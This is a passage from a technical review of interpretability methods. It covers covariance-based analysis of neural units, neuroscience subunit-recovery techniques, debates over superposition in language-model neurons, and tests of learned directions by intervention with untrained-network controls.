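Berkes and Wiskott tested the effect of a rotation on quadratic units trained on moving windows over natural images. The top two eigenvectors of one unit, with eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54, were striped patches with the same orientation, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. After a random rotation of all the excitatory filters, the patches looked much less orderly, but the orientation and width of the stripes were still recognisable.

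They recommend interpreting eigenvectors directly only when the linear term f is small, and then only those with the largest positive and negative eigenvalues. The others are better understood as changes to the unit's best stimulus. For example, adding one pattern that would be hard to interpret by itself curved the best stimulus's stripes. Discarding an eigenvector because it looks unstructured can therefore hide a change that the unit tolerates, such as a change in curvature.

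### Methods that recover subunits

In a subunit model, a cell adds up the outputs of several filters, called subunits, each with its own nonlinear function. Many visual and auditory neurons behave as if they combine similar subunits this way, according to *Efficient and direct estimation of a neural subunit model for sensory coding* (Vintch, Zaharia and colleagues, 2012). Neuroscientists have developed several methods to recover the subunits themselves, and each relies on an assumption that rules out most rotations.

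#### Shifted copies of one filter

Wu, Park and Pillow (2015), in *Convolutional Spike-triggered Covariance Analysis for Neural Subunit Models*, assume that a cell applies the same filter k at many positions. Each copy's output passes through a quadratic function, and the exponential of their weighted sum gives the firing rate. The logarithm of the rate is then quadratic in the input, with a matrix

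C = Kᵀ diag(w) K

where the rows of K are shifted copies of k, and w lists the weight at each position. For Gaussian inputs, C equals C_all⁻¹ − C_spike⁻¹, so the usual covariances are enough to estimate it. The last step is to search for the k and w that best reproduce C.

Wu and colleagues prove that C determines k and w, apart from their scale and a shift in position, if neither has a zero in its Fourier transform. In one simulation, this reduced a matrix with 820 distinct entries to 41 numbers. The proof for several kinds of filter is more restrictive. It again assumes perpendicular features, this time between kinds of filter, and it requires every kind to share the same pattern of weights, all with the same sign.

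They also fitted the model to 57 neurons from macaque visual cortex, where it predicted new responses better than a regularised quadratic model without the shift assumption. For one complex cell, they fitted a model with two kinds of filter, simulated responses from it, and ran the ordinary spike-triggered analysis on those responses. This reproduced the cell's STA, six excitatory directions and four suppressive ones, so two filters and their positions could account for ten covariance directions. One filter was excitatory and the other suppressive, a combination that their uniqueness proof doesn't cover.

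Convolutional networks apply shifted copies of a filter by design. The earlier unit that applied one 4 × 4 filter to 49 separate patches of a digit has 49 equal nonzero eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors are arbitrary mixtures of the 49 copies. But if we know the layout of the patches, we can recover the filter from the part of M that belongs to a single patch. That part is 2kkᵀ if the filter k has length 1, and its leading eigenvector is k.

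#### Filters without negative weights

*Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization* (Liu, Schreyer and colleagues, 2017) assumes instead that no pixel in a subunit has a negative weight. Suppose one subunit covers only the first pixel and another only the second. Rotating the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the negative weight violates the assumption. More generally, if every filter has a pixel that no other filter uses, the only rotations allowed are those that reorder the filters.

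Liu and colleagues took the 670 milliseconds of white noise before each spike of a salamander ganglion cell and reduced them to one image, using the time course of the STA. They approximated all these images as weighted sums of 20 non-negative patterns. Some patterns were compact spots and the rest looked like noise. When they applied the covariance method to the same images, no eigenvalues stood out clearly, and the eigenvectors were waves that extended across the receptive field. An array of similar subunits should produce such waves, because it makes the covariance matrix depend mainly on the distance between pixels.

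Liu and colleagues compared the recovered subunits with the cells that supply the ganglion cell's input, a check that is rarely possible for a subunit method. They recorded simultaneously from 17 bipolar cells and the ganglion cells. Nine of the bipolar cells had receptive fields that overlapped a recovered subunit by more than half, and by as much as 86%. Random rearrangements of the receptive fields rarely matched the subunits this well (p = 0.0068). Models with the recovered subunits also predicted responses to noise and photographs better than models with a single filter or with pixel-shuffled subunits.

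The method needs white noise and several thousand spikes, and it can't recover a bipolar cell's surround, where the preferred contrast is reversed. This seriously limits its use on image classifiers, because an edge-detecting filter needs both positive and negative weights. The same factorisation may be more useful on a network's hidden activations. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that features found this way in three families of language models steered the models' behaviour better than sparse autoencoder features did.

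#### Clusters of inputs

*Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* (Shah, Brackbill and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which each subunit applies an exponential function to its projection, and a saturating function is applied to the weighted sum of the subunits. An exponential rate shifts the distribution of Gaussian inputs without changing its shape. If the saturating function is ignored, the inputs before spikes therefore form one round cluster per subunit, centred on that subunit's filter. The method assigns each of these inputs partly to every cluster, averages the inputs in each cluster, and repeats.

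Suppose two such subunits have equally weighted filters u and v, each of length 1 and 60° apart. The clouds are then centred on u and v. The STA points along u + v, and the covariance has one eigenvalue raised by 0.25, along u − v. The cluster centres recover the filters, but they are only 1 apart and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1, so the clouds overlap heavily and separating them takes many spikes.

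In 91 OFF parasol cells, a type of ganglion cell in the macaque retina, the best number of subunits was usually four to six. The subunits were compact and covered each receptive field with little overlap, although the basic method makes no assumption about their position. They were larger and fewer than the bipolar cells known to supply these neurons, so Shah and colleagues interpret them as groups of bipolar cells. With a finer noise stimulus, even 97 minutes of data gave one filter that resembled the whole receptive field and several that were mostly noise. Adding a penalty on isolated pixels restored compact subunits.

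A later simulation supports this interpretation. In *Applying Super-Resolution and Tomography Concepts to Identify Receptive Field Subunits*, clustering found only groups of subunits from about 30,000 spikes and coarse noise. With about 300,000 spikes and finer noise, it found many more of the true subunits. Both runs used the correct number of subunits, which an experimenter would not know.

### Mixed-concept units

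Even a perfect list of a unit's subunits might not be a list of meaningful features, because the unit itself may mix concepts. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, use the term "superposition" for when a single unit responds to a mixture of unrelated patterns. The usual explanation is that a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If only a few features are active at once, a network can give every feature its own direction and tolerate some interference. Each unit then helps represent many features.

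The most famous mixed unit, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a unit would be especially hard to analyse with the covariance. If it squared and added two perpendicular projections with equal weight, one for cats and one for cars, the eigenvectors could be any two perpendicular blends of the cat and car directions.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. It estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Here a neuron is a hidden unit, and a pole is the positive or negative side of its output. Two projects in 2023 had reported much lower figures. In one, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in the other, only about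 1.7% of units counted as interpretable.

According to Cammarata, many apparent mixtures arise when a unit's role gradually expands during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which no longer contains the original letters. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy late layers to its design. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with an improved architecture, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. The 90% estimate is less certain because it comes from preliminary audits and depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly one defines a unit's role.

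*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of another model, adds tests that depend less on judgement. Setting the weakest 92.2% of unit activations to zero in each forward pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of units were 95% accurate in distinguishing passages a unit responds to from random text. Units had most of their effect when their outputs were extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

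This is a reason to analyse a unit's positive and negative outputs separately and to concentrate on strong responses. An average over ordinary noise could mostly reflect weak activity that has little effect on the rest of the network.

Other studies also found single units useful, though they measured different things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that units give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error, and found that larger models need a smaller share of their units but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts do not test Cammarata's 90% estimate,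 since a unit can have one function even if many units are active at once.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what units contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one example, a unit promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one meaning, but a covariance probe examines its inputs, which come from two unrelated subjects, so the probe could find two unrelated patterns. The 1% figure is therefore encouraging about outputs, but it is little evidence of how simple a probe's results would be.

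The answer may also depend on the network and the part of it being studied. For the older image classifier AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the principal components of the activations give more complete and interpretable explanations than single units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in a language model's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, but not in the model's hidden units. One reason given is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

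### Probing a learned direction

If a feature is spread over many units, the experimenter can probe a direction in the space of activations instead. Let h(x) be the list of a layer's outputs for input x, and let q be a direction in that space. The projection y = q·h(x) is a single number, so the response-weighted formulas apply to it unchanged. Its matrix is simply a weighted sum of the matrices of the individual units:

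M = Σ qⱼMⱼ

One set of noise inputs is therefore enough to analyse every direction in the layer. Suppose one unit returns (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)² and another returns (f₁·x)² − (f₂·x)², where f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. The first unit's matrix has two equal nonzero eigenvalues, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane of f₁ and f₂ can serve as the corresponding eigenvectors. But half the sum of the two outputs is (f₁·x)², and the matrix for that combination has f₁ as its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue.

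A second unit can also help identify the filters in the 60-degree example. Suppose unit A returns (u·x)² + (v·x)² and unit B returns (u·x)² + 3(v·x)². Neither matrix has u or v as an eigenvector. But within the plane of u and v, the eigenvectors of M_B M_A⁻¹ are u and v, with eigenvalues 1 and 3. This works because the two units use the same filters in different proportions. It would fail if the proportions were equal or if each unit had its own filters.

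Sparse autoencoders are a common source of directions to probe. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the autoencoder's first layer applies a linear map and a ReLU to the activations. Each output is a learned feature that an experimenter can use as y. Because of the ReLU, the matrices of the original units no longer add up to the feature's matrix, but the experimenter can still compute it from the stored activations without running the original network again.

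A learned direction can have more than one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. The first result is another reason to repeat a probe at several noise sizes.

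### Testing a direction by intervention

To test whether a recovered direction matters on real data, the experimenter can change real inputs along it. For a direction w of length 1, the input

x′ = x − (w·x)w + tw

has projection t on w and is otherwise the same as x. If w is an excitatory quadratic feature, the output should rise as t moves away from a minimum in either direction. The minimum need not be at zero, because w may interact with other parts of the image. Setting t to zero erases the direction, as Belrose and Rigg did for the linear directions of a digit classifier. The comparison should include random directions, and also directions along which the data vary as much as they do along w. Otherwise, a large effect might only mean that the experimenter changed the image a great deal.

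Shah and colleagues used a related test on retinal cells. They removed from each stimulus the part that the linear receptive field responds to, so a model with only that receptive field would predict no response to what remained. The cells still responded, OFF cells more than ON cells, and the subunit model predicted the responses much better than the linear model did. To run the same test on a network, one would remove the component along b before varying a suspected quadratic feature.

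Changing the input can confirm that a direction matters, but can't show that it is one of the network's features. In the 60-degree example, the unit's average output for white noise is 2. Erasing u, one of the unit's two filters, reduces it to 0.75, while erasing the leading eigenvector, a blend of both filters, reduces it further, to 0.5.

Separating the filters requires a change inside the network. If one hidden unit computes (u·x)² and another computes (v·x)², switching off the first removes exactly that term from the output. Shone and Dunlap switched units off and also moved their outputs to other layers to check whether the meaning stayed the same. In further experiments, reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that adding the output vectors of selected units steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The steering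 result is evidence about a unit's effects on later layers, so a covariance probe of its inputs would still need its own test.

Interventions also need an untrained network as a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The covariance has the same weakness. The output of a random ReLU network curves along some directions, so the covariance's largest eigenvalues can pass a shuffling test, and erasing those directions can change the output. To attribute a feature to training, the experimenter has to run the whole analysis on untrained copies of the network and show that the feature, or its effect, is absent in them.
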